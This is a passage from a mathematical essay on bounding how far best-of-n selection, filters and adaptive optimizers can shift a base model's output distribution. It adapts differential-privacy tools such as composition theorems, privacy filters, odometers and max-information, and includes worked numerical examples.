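The worst case for L is 69.3 nats and the mean is 19.3. L exceeds 39.6 only if the hundred exponential variables sum to less than 59.4, when their expected sum is 100. This sum follows a gamma distribution, so the probability is one in a million. A normal approximation would overestimate the threshold at 43 nats, because L has a shorter tail above its mean than below it. Steinke's exact formula for δ lowers the threshold from 39.6 to 39.0.

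A much smaller δ costs little more. For δ = 10⁻¹², the threshold rises from 39.6 to 46.9 nats.

The table gives the totals in nats for 100 fresh selections. A hard filter with pass share 1/n has the worst-case total in every run.

| Candidates per selection | Worst case | Exceeded with probability 10⁻⁶ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.3 | 39.6 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 138.6 | 94.0 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 230.3 | 176.8 | 140.3 |
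| 100 | 460.5 | 401.7 | 361.5 |

The reduction never exceeds 59.4 nats, however large n is, while the worst case grows with log n, so the reduction matters most when selection is mild. With 100 candidates per selection, best-of-n adds nearly as much divergence as a hard filter that passes one output in a hundred.

Best-of-n also doesn't follow the ε√k pattern. Its mean total grows in proportion to the number of stages, and only the variation around that mean grows with the square root. Over 1,000 best-of-2 selections, the one-in-a-million threshold is about 265 nats, or 0.26 per stage. The per-stage threshold can approach 0.193 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-2, but can't go below it for small δ.

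### Ties and scores that change along the way

The calculation assumed that there are no ties and that outputs are individually improbable, but the bound on Q(E) holds without these assumptions. If an output covers an interval of ranks, one can draw a rank at random from that interval. Ranks are then uniform under the base, and the highest rank under best-of-n has the same density as before. Because the output is a function of the rank, any event about outputs is also an event about ranks, so the same bound applies.

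This holds even if the scorer at each step depends on the history. After any history, the rank of a fresh base draw is uniform and the rank of the winner has density n·u^(n−1), so the ranks at different steps are independent. Regehr and colleagues state the general rule that if a stage's log-ratio has the same distribution after every history, the total is distributed like a sum of independent terms.

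For other filters, the exact distribution may be unknown. A cap on the Rényi divergence at each stage is then enough, and it needs to hold in only one direction. The caps add at a fixed order α, as in Mironov's theorem, and Markov's inequality turns a total of D_α into the threshold

t = D_α + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Mroueh bounds the Rényi divergence of order α for best-of-n by (1/(α − 1)) · log(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)). For 100 best-of-2 selections, the best α is about 2.56, which gives a threshold of 41.2 nats, 1.6 above the exact 39.6. Using Rényi divergence is the simplest way to apply the idea of advanced composition to selection, because the proof doesn't use a lower bound on the log-ratio.

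### What the saving does to rare events

A good choice of t and δ depends on how rare the event is. For best-of-n, we can compute the largest possible Q(E) directly instead of choosing them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the event that has the largest Q(E) for a given base probability consists of the histories with the highest log-ratios. Here those are the histories whose ranks have the largest product.

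Two sections ago, we considered a response made of 15 best-of-4 blocks and a failure with base probability 10⁻¹². The table compares the earlier bounds with the direct calculation for that response and two longer pipelines.

| Pipeline | P(E) | KL bound on Q(E) | Max-divergence bound | Largest possible Q(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 best-of-4 blocks | 10⁻¹² | 0.37 | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 best-of-4 blocks | 10⁻¹² | 0.49 | none | 0.0016 |
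| 100 best-of-2 selections | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.36 | none | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

For 15 blocks, the direct calculation improves on the max-divergence bound by a factor of about 20. It cannot be improved much further, because the failure described earlier, which needs a particular outcome in every block, reaches 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the other two rows the failure is rare, though neither of the earlier bounds shows this.

All of this depends on fresh draws. In the knockout tournament, the same candidate passes through every round, and the champion has a log-ratio close to log 2 in almost every round. The terms of the sum rise and fall together, so averaging over more rounds doesn't bring the total down.

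## What if an optimizer sets each stage's cost as it goes?

So far, each stage's cap has been a number the designers fixed in advance, even when the filter depended on the history. But an optimizer may set the caps as it goes. For example, a program that writes a report by best-of-n might draw 2 candidates for a sentence when the draft is going well and 50 when it is going badly. The cap on that sentence's max-divergence, log n, is then random. Such a pipeline is fully adaptive, meaning that both the filter and its cap may depend on the history at each stage. The number of stages may depend on the history too, since stopping early is the same as setting every later cap to zero.

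Rogers, Roth and colleagues first studied this problem, for differential privacy, in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). They describe an analyst who keeps querying a private dataset until an answer passes some threshold. The total privacy loss can't be bounded in advance because the analyst might never stop. They ask whether, if the analyst happens to stop after k queries, a composition theorem can be applied as though k had been fixed from the start.

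Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this setting. A budget rule, which they call a privacy filter, checks each proposed stage against a preset limit and halts the pipeline before the total exceeds it. A running bound, which they call a privacy odometer, needs no preset limit. It is updated after every stage, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true log-ratio stays below it at all stages simultaneously. The optimizer can therefore stop at any time and the latest bound still holds.

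### Costs that are single numbers

With max-divergence, full adaptivity costs nothing extra. Let ε_t(x_<t) be the cap on stage t after the history x_<t, and suppose a budget rule permits a stage only if the caps along the current history, including the new one, sum to at most B. Then for every history

Q(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂(x₁) + … + ε_T(x_<T)) · P(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ e^B · P(x₁, …, x_T).

Each history has its own inequality, so it doesn't matter if another history would have had different caps. For best-of-n, the numbers of candidates along any history must multiply to at most e^B. If that limit is 1,000, an optimizer could start with best-of-10 and, after seeing the result, choose either two more stages of best-of-10 or one of best-of-100. Either way, a failure with a base probability of one in a million ends up with a probability of at most one in a thousand.

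By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is the average of the summed stage costs over the selected histories. If the sum is at most B on every history, the total is also at most B.

Rényi divergence of a fixed order α above 1 takes more work, because an average of exponentials doesn't split into a sum. Let ρ_t be the Rényi cap on stage t, which may depend on the history, and let Z_t be the log-ratio of that stage's output. Define M₀ = 1 and

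M_t = exp( (α − 1) · Σ_{s≤t} (Z_s − ρ_s) ).

Once the history before stage t is known, ρ_t is fixed. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the average of e^((α−1)Z_t) over the selected outputs is then at most e^((α−1)ρ_t), so the expected value of M_t is at most M_{t−1}. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. If a supermartingale can't go below zero, then by the optional stopping theorem no rule for when to stop can raise its expected value above its starting value, which here is 1.

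Now let the pipeline run until the budget rule halts it. At that point the caps sum to at most B, so M is at least exp((α − 1)(L − B)), where L is the log-ratio of the whole history. Since the expected value of M is at most 1,

E_Q[e^((α−1)L)] ≤ e^((α−1)B),

which is another way of writing D_α(Q‖P) ≤ B.

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, designed a budget rule of this kind to track each person's own estimated loss rather than the worst case over everyone in the dataset. The supermartingale proof follows Whitehouse and colleagues, who also allow each stage a small probability of unbounded loss. *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) reaches the same result by integrating out the last stage first. That stage contributes at most the budget left by the earlier stages, and the argument then repeats for the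 stage before it. Like Mironov's theorem for fixed caps, the rule covers hard filters and best-of-n.

An optimizer may also run several subtasks at once and use the results of one to steer another. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) proves, for the usual privacy measures, that a budget rule valid for one-shot stages remains valid when interactive stages run concurrently. In selection, if the rule charges every step according to the joint history of all the subtasks, interleaving them produces one longer history, so the proofs above apply unchanged.

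### Bounds that hold whenever the optimizer stops

For max-divergence, the running sum of the caps bounds the total so far on every run. Advanced composition gives smaller totals but excludes a fraction δ of runs. Rogers and colleagues showed that putting the stages' actual costs into its formula doesn't in general give a valid bound.

Their counterexample uses the same small ε at every stage and adapts only the stopping time. Suppose that, for any number of stages fixed in advance, a formula gives a threshold that the log-ratio exceeds with probability 1 percent. An optimizer checks the log-ratio after 100, 10,000, 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion stages, and stops the first time it exceeds the threshold for that stage. Nearly all the random variation at each checkpoint has built up since the previous one, so the five checks are almost independent and the chance of a violation is close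 to 5 percent. The number of widely spaced checkpoints that fit into n stages grows with log n. A running bound has to divide δ among them, which adds a term of order log log n under its square root.

Rogers and colleagues proved that no running bound can avoid this term, although a budget rule can. The two tools therefore differ here, though they coincide when all the costs are fixed in advance. The difference matters little in practice when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is in privacy work.

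A budget rule escapes because it has to hold only up to one preset total. Whitehouse and colleagues measure progress by v, the sum of the squared caps ε_t², instead of by the number of stages. Their rule halts before

v/2 + √(2v · log(1/δ))

passes the limit, and this matches advanced composition, constants included. With δ = 10⁻⁶, a limit of 5.8 nats permits any mixture of stages with v up to 1: 100 stages at ε = 0.1, or 50 of them followed by 12 at ε = 0.2 if the optimizer changes its mind halfway. The original rule from 2016 needs a limit of about 8.7 nats to permit the same 100 stages.

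Whitehouse and colleagues also give three running bounds. The first is a straight line in v, tuned to touch the advanced composition curve at a chosen point. The mixture bound averages over many such lines, and the stitched bound joins several of them. The table lists the values of all three bounds in nats for δ = 10⁻⁶, with the line tuned to v = 1 and typical settings for the other two.

| Sum of squared caps, v | Advanced composition at one preset v | Line tuned to v = 1 | Mixture bound | Stitched bound |
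|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 3.02 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 6.17 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 12.51 | 15.14 | 13.45 | 14.27 |

Allowing stopping at any time therefore loosens the last two bounds by 7 to 14 percent. For very large v, the stitched bound becomes the tightest of the three.

These formulas assume that no log-ratio falls below −ε, so among filters they cover only mild soft ones. For selection in general, the supermartingale M supplies a running bound of its own. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for whole paths, states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that at every stage

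L_t ≤ ρ₁ + … + ρ_t + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

For best-of-2 selections at order 2.56 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 0.32 nats per stage plus 8.9. After 100 stages it equals 41.2 nats, the same as the Rényi threshold for a pipeline of exactly 100 stages, so in this case the bound also holds at all other times without being any looser at stage 100. It is looser far from the length for which the order was chosen. After 1,000 stages it is 332 nats, whereas an order chosen for that length gives 272.

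The optimizer can also vary n as it goes. At the same order, best-of-10 has a cap of 1.74 nats. After 50 best-of-2 selections, an optimizer could switch to best-of-10 for 9 more based on the draft. The log-ratio would still stay below 41.2 nats except with probability one in a million.

### Charging for outcomes instead of caps

All the budget rules so far measure a stage by what it might have done. A stage with an ordinary output adds little to the log-ratio, and a rule could take that into account. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) sorts budget rules by the information they use: only the plan fixed in advance, the plan and the stages chosen along the way, or both of these and the stages' outcomes. It proves that each step up can permit arbitrarily more stages under the same privacy guarantee.

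In selection, a rule that uses outcomes can keep the max-divergence at or below B by permitting a new stage only if the log-ratio of the history so far, plus the cap on the new stage, is at most B. No history can then end with a log-ratio above B. With B = 20 nats, a rule that adds up caps of log 2 permits 28 best-of-2 selections. The outcome-based rule continues until the log-ratio itself passes 19.3. Each selection adds 0.193 nats on average, so this rule permits between 100 and 104 selections on average.

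The extra stages can do harm because the outcome-based rule lets nearly every run finish close to the limit, while few runs come close under the other rule. Applying the outcome-based rule also requires the log-ratio of each output. For best-of-n, calculating this requires the winner's rank among all base outputs, which developers usually have to estimate.

Relying on realized outcomes is riskier when the guarantee leaves out a fraction δ of runs. Suppose each stage puts a probability of 10⁻⁶ on some output that is impossible under the base, and otherwise follows the base. The log-ratio so far stays near zero until such an output occurs, so a rule that checks only the log-ratio keeps permitting another stage. After a million stages, 63 percent of runs have produced an impossible output. The rule fails because the log-ratio of a run without such an output doesn't show how often the run risked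 producing one. Taylor and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic rule that knows only the accumulated loss and the present and future stages can guarantee (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every process and still be minimally useful.

In privacy, the moment of halting can also leak information, because the log-ratio depends on the secret data. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) counts this leak as part of the loss. Halting adds nothing to the divergence in selection, because selection compares one known pair of distributions and the halting point is a function of the history.

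### A KL limit that holds only on average

Developers often limit the average KL divergence of a whole pipeline instead of capping it on every history. An optimizer can then concentrate the divergence on a few histories. Suppose again that 1 percent of base openings are in verse. The optimizer leaves the other openings alone, but after a verse opening it applies a hard filter that passes one continuation in e¹⁰⁰. The filter adds 100 nats of divergence on 1 percent of histories, so the average is 1 nat.

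The report is correct, since the KL divergence of this pipeline from the base is 1 nat. But 1 percent of its outputs belong to a set with a base probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If the optimizer had instead applied a 1-nat hard filter of the same kind to every history, no output would have become more than e times as likely. An optimizer rewarded for reaching a rare outcome can therefore do better by concentrating the divergence on a few histories.

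A rule that caps the total KL divergence along every history at 1 nat would forbid the 100-nat stage but wouldn't solve the problem, because a single stage's KL divergence is also an average. As in the earlier rare-event example, one soft filter can raise an event's probability from e^(−100) to 1 percent with a KL divergence of 0.94 nats, which the rule allows. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds the same weakness in KL limits on a policy and shows that a limit on the χ² divergence, which is e^(D₂) − 1, restrains rare actions much more strongly.

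The useful protection is therefore a cap that applies to every history and uses a measure that weights large ratios heavily. For the set of verse outputs above, a 1-nat limit on the order-2 Rényi divergence allows a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻²³, and a 1-nat limit on the max-divergence allows at most 10⁻⁴⁵.

### Checking the exact cost of each history

Single numbers waste some of the budget, because they replace the whole distribution of a stage's log-ratio with one summary of it. The exact cost of a stage is a curve. For each multiplier x above zero, let

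h(x) = max over events E of [Q(E) − x · P(E)].

The curve gives, for each x, the smallest δ for which Q(E) ≤ x · P(E) + δ holds for every event E. When designers fix the stages in advance and each stage's curve doesn't depend on the history, a computer can combine the curves into the exact curve of the pipeline. The natural budget rule for an optimizer would combine the curves of the stages chosen so far in a given history with the curve of the proposed stage, and permit the stage if the result stays within a budget curve.

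Two groups independently proved in 2026 that this rule is invalid in general, because every history can pass the check while the pipeline as a whole breaks the budget. The groups were Regehr and colleagues, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. Tran and colleagues thank Regehr for finding a gap in an earlier version of one of their theorems. In their counterexample, every stage adds Gaussian noise to a statistic computed on a random half of the data, a method widely used to train private machine-learning models. Depending on what it sees in the first stage, an optimizer then runs either two moderately revealing stages or one that reveals almost nothing and one that reveals a lot.

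The same failure occurs in selection with only two stages of best-of-n or hard filtering. Stage one is a best-of-2 with no ties. Stage two works on a fresh draw and is either another best-of-2 or a hard filter that keeps 60 percent of base outputs. The budget requires that Q(E) be at most 2.96 · P(E) + 0.0126 for every event E.

If the stage-one winner has rank u, it has become 2u times as likely as under the base. For the whole history to become more than 2.96 times as likely, stage two has to supply a factor of more than y = 1.48/u. The curves of the two options at y are

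best-of-2: (1 − y/2)² for y up to 2, and zero beyond;

hard filter: 1 − 0.6y for y up to 5/3, and zero beyond.

Averaging over the stage-one winner, whose rank has density 2u, gives the largest value of Q(E) − 2.96 · P(E). With best-of-2 in both stages, this is

∫ 2u · (1 − 0.74/u)² du from u = 0.74 to 1, or 0.01257.

With the hard filter as stage two, it is

∫ 2u · (1 − 0.888/u) du from u = 0.888 to 1, or 0.01254.

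Both plans are within the budget, so the natural rule permits either one after any stage-one outcome. The two curves cross at y = 1.6, which corresponds to rank u = 0.925, so an optimizer that uses the hard filter above that rank and best-of-2 below it gets the larger contribution in each range.

| Stage two | Contribution from winners of rank 0.74 to 0.925 | Contribution from higher ranks | Total |
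|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.004812 | 0.007758 | 0.012570 |
| Hard filter keeping 60% | 0.001369 | 0.011175 | 0.012544 |
| Chosen by the stage-one outcome | 0.004812 | 0.011175 | 0.015987 |

The total is about 0.0160, which is 27 percent higher than either fixed plan reaches. After a high-ranking winner, only a modest further factor is needed, so the optimizer uses the hard filter, which gives every surviving output a factor of 1.67. It switches to best-of-2 after a middling winner, because 1.67 isn't enough then and best-of-2 sometimes gives more, up to 2.

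The event that breaks the budget has a base probability of 6.5 percent. Under the budget, its probability after selection should be at most 20.5 percent, but it is 20.8 percent. The excess is small here, but the guarantee was supposed to hold for every event, so it has failed.

### The worst case as a dynamic program

Regehr and colleagues show how to compute the true worst case for any budget rule. Let V(x) be the largest value of Q(E) − x · P(E) that an optimizer can reach under the rule. If it plays a first stage whose output becomes r times as likely, what remains is a shorter game with the multiplier x/r in place of x. Therefore

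V(x) = max over permitted first stages of E_Q[ V_next(x/r) ],

where V_next is the corresponding value under the rule that remains after that stage. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. When no stages remain, the value is 1 − x or zero, whichever is larger.

The equation shows the error in the natural rule. For two stages, the rule computes the average for each stage-two option and then checks the larger one. But the optimizer sees r before it chooses, so the maximum belongs inside the average, and an average of maxima can exceed the maximum of the averages. In the example, the two options have averages of 0.01257 and 0.01254, while the average of the larger contribution for each r is 0.01599. No single strategy is worst for every x, because an optimizer has to choose its stages for one multiplier.

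The two results can differ only if the options' curves cross. If one option has the higher curve at every x, the optimizer prefers it after every outcome, so seeing the outcome doesn't help. Regehr and colleagues prove that the natural rule is valid for every budget if the stages and all their combinations are totally ordered, meaning that of any two curves, one is at least as high as the other everywhere. They also prove a partial converse. If two available combinations have curves that cross, and both have log-ratios that take more than one finite value, then there is a budget that an optimizer can break. The log-ratio condition excludes hard filters, but the calculation above shows that a hard filter can still take part in a failure when the other stages are of a different kind.

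Several cases follow directly.

- Single-number costs are always ordered, since of two numbers one is at least as large as the other. Tran and colleagues give this as the reason why budget rules based on Rényi divergence escape the problem.
- Hard filters alone are safe. A filter with pass share p has the curve 1 − px or zero, which rises everywhere as p falls, and combining hard filters on fresh draws gives another hard filter.
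- Gaussian noise stages are safe for a similar reason, because their combinations are again Gaussian.
- Best-of-n selections are safe for two stages but not for three. A larger n always has the higher curve, but a combination of two best-of-2 selections isn't comparable with one best-of-3. The pair has the larger max-divergence, log 4 against log 3, while best-of-3 has the larger KL divergence, 0.43 nats against 0.39.

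The last case shows how easily an ordinary optimizer could run into the problem. After seeing one selected sentence, it only has to choose whether to make two light selections next or a single heavier one. Filtering also becomes unsafe at the third stage when each stage has a two-sided ε-differential privacy cap.

### Carrying a remaining budget forward

The repair that Regehr and colleagues propose is to keep track of what is left instead of what has been spent. Let B be the current budget curve and L the curve of the proposed stage. The rule permits the stage if L is nowhere above B. It then replaces B with a new curve B′, chosen so that

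L combined with B′ stays within B.

They call B′ a residue of the budget. The proof works backwards. If all later play costs at most B′, whatever the optimizer does, then this stage and all later play together cost at most L combined with B′, which is within B. The natural rule fails because it tests each continuation separately, whereas a residue is a single curve that must cover all permitted continuations at once.

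The familiar rules are special cases. Any stage with a max-divergence of at most ε has a curve no higher than that of a hard filter with pass share e^(−ε). If B is the curve of such a hard filter, subtracting each stage's cap from the remaining max-divergence always gives a valid residue.

In the 2.96 example, a small change to the menu removes the optimizer's gain from seeing the stage-one outcome. Suppose the optimizer may still choose best-of-2 as stage two, but the hard filter has to keep at least 63 percent of base outputs instead of 60. At a pass share of 63 percent, the two curves meet at y = 1.48, the smallest factor that stage two could need to supply, and the best-of-2 curve is higher from there on. The total at this multiplier therefore stays at 0.01257.

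The lowest curve that covers every continuation that individually fits the budget may not be a residue, for the same reason that the natural rule fails. Regehr and colleagues instead restrict the residue B′ to Gaussian curves and take the largest that fits. When the stages are small and the budget is large, this permits on average about 57 percent more differentially private stages than the earlier Gaussian rule, and asymptotically as many as a plan fixed in advance.

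### How far can the natural rule overshoot?

For privacy, the damage from setting costs adaptively is limited. Suppose a natural rule enforces an (ε, δ) budget over at most k stages, and every stage has a symmetric cost, meaning that its log-ratio has the same distribution whichever of the two output distributions comes first. Regehr and colleagues prove that the whole interaction then satisfies a (χ(ε + 1), χδ) guarantee, where χ grows only as O(log k) for fixed ε and δ. They don't know whether this growth is necessary.

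Symmetry is natural in privacy, where the two datasets are interchangeable, but selection is generally asymmetric. The KL divergence of best-of-2 from the base is 0.193 nats, while that of the base from best-of-2 is 0.307 nats. For a hard filter, the reverse divergence is infinite. The O(log k) limit therefore doesn't apply to most of the pipelines considered here.

A cruder limit holds without symmetry. Suppose the optimizer might use any of N plans, where a plan is a complete sequence of filters, and the natural rule has checked that Q(E) ≤ x · P(E) + δ for each plan on its own. Split an event E into N parts according to the plan that the optimizer followed on each history. Within each part, every history has the same probability as it would if that plan had been fixed in advance, so the part exceeds x times its base probability by at most δ. Adding the parts gives

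Q(E) ≤ x · P(E) + N · δ.

In the two-stage example, N is 2, and adding the two plans' figures gives an upper bound of 0.0251, compared with the true value of 0.0160. With two options at each of ten stages, N is 1,024, so a designer who relies on this bound has to check every plan against a δ about a thousand times smaller than the target for the whole pipeline.

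## What does it cost to choose among pipelines after seeing their results?

A budget rule covers a single pipeline. If an optimizer runs many pipelines and keeps only the output it prefers, that choice is a further selection that none of the individual budgets includes.

### The log K surcharge

Suppose an optimizer runs K pipelines, each with a max-divergence of at most ε from the base, and keeps one output. That output can lie in a set E only if at least one of the K outputs does, so

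Q(E) ≤ Q₁(E) + … + Q_K(E) ≤ K · e^ε · P(E) = e^(ε + log K) · P(E).

This holds for every E, so the kept output has a max-divergence of at most ε + log K. The pipelines may share components or depend on each other's results, as long as each one stays within its cap after every history. With K = 1,000, the search adds at most about 6.9 nats.

The bound is nearly exact for rare events. Suppose E has a base probability of one in a million, each pipeline raises this to one in 100,000 (ε = log 10), and the optimizer picks an output in E whenever there is one. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 outputs lies in E is 0.00995, and the bound is 0.01.

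Capping the KL divergence of each pipeline doesn't guarantee a small divergence after choosing among their results. In an earlier example, a soft filter raised an event's probability from e^(−100) to 1 percent with a KL divergence of 0.94 nats. An optimizer that runs this filter 1,000 times and looks for the event fails to find it in only about 4 of every 100,000 searches. The total KL divergence is then almost 100 nats, whereas adding log K, with K = 1,000, to the filter's 0.94 nats gives only 7.8.

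Choosing a pipeline independently of the outputs does not increase the divergence bound. If the optimizer picks pipeline k with probability w_k without looking at the outputs, the result is the mixture w₁Q₁ + … + w_K·Q_K. Each Q_k is at most e^ε · P, so the mixture is too. The same bound holds if the optimizer examines 1,000 outputs, chooses a pipeline, discards all the outputs and draws a fresh one from that pipeline. The bound increases only when the optimizer keeps an output that influenced the choice.

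### Retrying until something passes

Many programs run a pipeline, test the output, and try again if it fails. If a share p of the pipeline's outputs pass, the accepted output follows the pipeline's distribution conditioned on passing. The loop is therefore a hard filter and adds log(1/p) nats, however many tries it takes. With p = 0.1, it adds 2.3 nats even if the program allows a million tries. The log K bound for a million tries would be 13.8 nats.

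If the program stops after N failed tries and returns nothing, each output is at most (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p times as likely as under the pipeline. For p = 0.1, the natural logarithm of this factor is 1.87 at N = 10 and approaches 2.3 as N grows.

An optimizer without a fixed test may simply stop when it is satisfied and keep the best output so far. Let T be the number of runs, and suppose that the decision to start another run depends only on the results already seen. If each run stays within ε after every history, then

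Q(E) ≤ Σ_t Pr(run t takes place and lands in E) ≤ Σ_t Pr(run t takes place) · e^ε · P(E) = E[T] · e^ε · P(E).

Choosing among pipelines after seeing their results therefore adds at most the logarithm of the average number of runs to the divergence bound. Both earlier results are special cases, since the number of runs T is always K for a fixed search and averages 1/p for a retry loop. An optimizer that averages 40 runs adds at most 3.7 nats, even if it occasionally makes thousands. The average has to include abandoned runs, which developers may not record.

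### Choices that depend on test data

Drawing a fresh output avoids the selection penalty only if every pipeline is within its cap. Developers often know a pipeline's failure rate only from tests, and choosing by test results favours pipelines that did well by chance.

Suppose each of 1,000 pipelines fails in 1 percent of runs. A single pipeline has just under a 5 percent chance of completing 299 test runs without a failure, so 299 clean runs are reasonable evidence against a 1 percent failure rate. But about 50 of the 1,000 pipelines will have clean records by luck, and an optimizer that searches for a clean record will almost certainly find one. To keep the chance of being misled at 5 percent, each pipeline must have at most a 0.05/1,000 chance of passing by luck, which requires 986 clean runs.

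Dwork and colleagues prove the general form of this correction. Let X be the data and Y the choice made from it, with |𝒴| possible values. If each fixed choice has probability at most b of giving a misleading result on X, then the choice made after seeing X has probability at most |𝒴| · b of doing so. This is a description-length bound, because the factor |𝒴| depends only on how many choices could have been reported. In a sequence of adaptive choices, the numbers of options at each step multiply, so their logarithms add.

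The number of possible reports can be much smaller than the number of checks suggests. A thousand yes-or-no checks on the same data have 2^1,000 possible sets of answers, or 693 nats. If the process stops at the third failure, there are at most 167 million possible sets, or 18.9 nats. Dwork and colleagues base a validation method, SparseValidate, on the idea that the answers reveal little about the data when most checks give the expected answer.

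### Max-information

Counting treats every choice among K options alike, even one that barely depends on the data. Dwork and colleagues therefore define the max-information between X and Y as the smallest k for which

Pr(X = x | Y = y) ≤ e^k · Pr(X = x)

for every x and y. (They use powers of 2 and count k in bits.) It is the max-divergence of the actual pair (X, Y) from an independent pair with the same separate distributions. The approximate version allows a failure probability β, and then for any bad event O

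Pr((X, Y) in O) ≤ e^k · max_y Pr((X, y) in O) + β.

One can therefore compute the risk for a choice fixed in advance, multiply it by e^k, and add β. For an independent choice, k = 0.

A choice among |𝒴| options has β-approximate max-information of at most log(|𝒴|/β). This is because options with probability below β/|𝒴| have a total probability of at most β, and knowing the data can't make any other option more than |𝒴|/β times as likely. For 1,000 options and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 20.7 nats, much worse than the 6.9 nats from counting the options directly, but the max-information bound can be combined with bounds of other kinds.

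By the adaptive composition lemma of Dwork and colleagues, both the bounds and the failure probabilities add in such combinations. Suppose a first analysis has β₁-approximate max-information of at most k₁, and a second, which may use the first one's result, has β₂-approximate max-information of at most k₂ for every possible value of that result. Together they have (β₁ + β₂)-approximate max-information of at most k₁ + k₂.

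When β is zero, this is the familiar argument for caps that hold after every history. Dwork and colleagues show that an analysis's max-information, taken over all possible data distributions, equals the largest max-divergence between its results on any two datasets. The bounds must hold for every data distribution because learning the first result changes the distribution of the data used in the second analysis.

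### Why mutual information is too weak

Mutual information is the KL divergence of (X, Y) from the independent pair, so, like other KL bounds, it limits rare events only weakly. Dwork and colleagues point out that a bad event with probability δ under independence can still have probability k/(2 log(1/δ)) when the mutual information is k. With k = 1 nat and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 3.6 percent.

Suppose an optimizer draws a million independent outputs from the base, then keeps one at random 99 percent of the time and the highest-scoring one the other 1 percent. The mutual information between the outputs and the choice is only 0.082 nats. If the outputs in an event of probability 10⁻⁶ score highest, at least one of the million falls in that event 63 percent of the time. The kept output therefore falls in it with probability 0.0063, about 6,300 times the base rate. The max-information is 9.2 nats,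 which allows an increase of up to a factor of 10,000.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) show in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* that a mutual information of m bits implies a β-approximate max-information of at most k bits, with β = (m + 0.54)/k, for any k above zero. Since β falls only as 1/k, reducing it to one in a million requires a k of more than half a million bits, which makes the resulting bound too loose to rule anything out.

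### Maximal leakage

Max-information can also be too pessimistic. Suppose an optimizer switches from pipeline 1 to pipeline 2 only if pipeline 1's output fails a test that one output in a million fails. Learning that it switched raises the probability of a failed test from one in a million to certainty, so the max-information is log 10^6, or 13.8 nats. Counting the two options gives a bound of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

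Maximal leakage, a measure from research on secrecy, avoids this problem. For finitely many values, Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, give it as

ℒ(X→Y) = log Σ_y max_x Pr(Y = y | X = x).

It never exceeds the logarithm of the number of options. It also bounds the risk directly, because replacing each Pr(y | x) by its largest value gives

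Pr((X, Y) in O) ≤ Σ_y max_x Pr(y | x) · Pr((X, y) in O) ≤ e^ℒ · max_y Pr((X, y) in O).

If X is the set of outputs from K pipelines, each within ε of the base, and Y is the optimizer's choice, then the kept output has a max-divergence from the base of at most ε + ℒ. In the worst case, ℒ is log K.

An optimizer that only mildly prefers high scores can leak far less than log K. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the optimizer keeps each output with probability proportional to e^(2 · score). Each output then has at most an e²/(e² + K − 1) chance of being kept, so the leakage stays below 2 nats for any K. With 1,000 pipelines, that is at least 4.9 nats less than if the optimizer always kept the highest-scoring output, though it will often keep a mediocre one.

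Leakage also composes adaptively. Esposito and colleagues recall the inequality

ℒ(X→(Y, Z)) ≤ ℒ(X→Y) + ℒ(X→Z | Y),

where the last term takes the worst case over the values of Y. As with max-divergence, the cap on the later choice must hold after every earlier result, and no failure probability enters.

### Noisy scores and the order of analyses

An optimizer can also limit its dependence on test data by adding noise to the scores it sees, as differentially private algorithms do. For n records and a pure guarantee of ε, Dwork and colleagues bound the max-information by εn nats for any data distribution. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, the data have what is called a product distribution, and the bound improves to

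ε²n/2 + ε√(n · log(2/β)/2).

With 10,000 records, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the general bound is 100 nats and the second is 3.2.

Rogers and colleagues extended the result for independent records to approximate differential privacy, the (ε, δ) version. Many analyses need this version because they add Gaussian noise, which gives only the approximate guarantee, or because they use advanced composition, which gives a tighter bound only if a δ is allowed. The max-information is of order ε²n + n√(δ/ε), and the failure probability is e^(−ε²n) plus a term of order n√(δ/ε). The theorem is useful only for large datasets or fairly large ε. In the example with 10,000 records, e^(−ε²n) alone is 37 percent.

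They also showed that the restriction to product distributions is necessary. In their counterexample, a first analysis reports a short summary of independent records, and an approximately private analysis follows. Each analysis looks harmless alone, but together they reveal the entire dataset. Once the summary is known, the records are no longer independent, so the bound for the approximately private analysis doesn't apply. If the approximately private analysis comes first, any sequence of analyses with bounded max-information may follow. Purely differentially private analyses and analyses with short outputs can come in either order.

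Rogers and colleagues turn these bounds into a corrected threshold for a statistical test chosen after looking at the data. To keep the chance of a false discovery at α, one should reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most (α − β)/e^k. With k = 3.2 nats and α = 5 percent, the threshold is about 0.2 percent. A free choice among 1,000 tests would require a threshold of 0.005 percent.

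### When the base goes through the same final selection

The bounds so far compare the final output with that of the untouched base model. Developers may instead know how the base model behaves with a selection step attached. Suppose they have long used best-of-100 and know how often the result goes wrong. If they add a new filter with a max-divergence of ε before the selection step, how far can the selected outputs move from what they were before?

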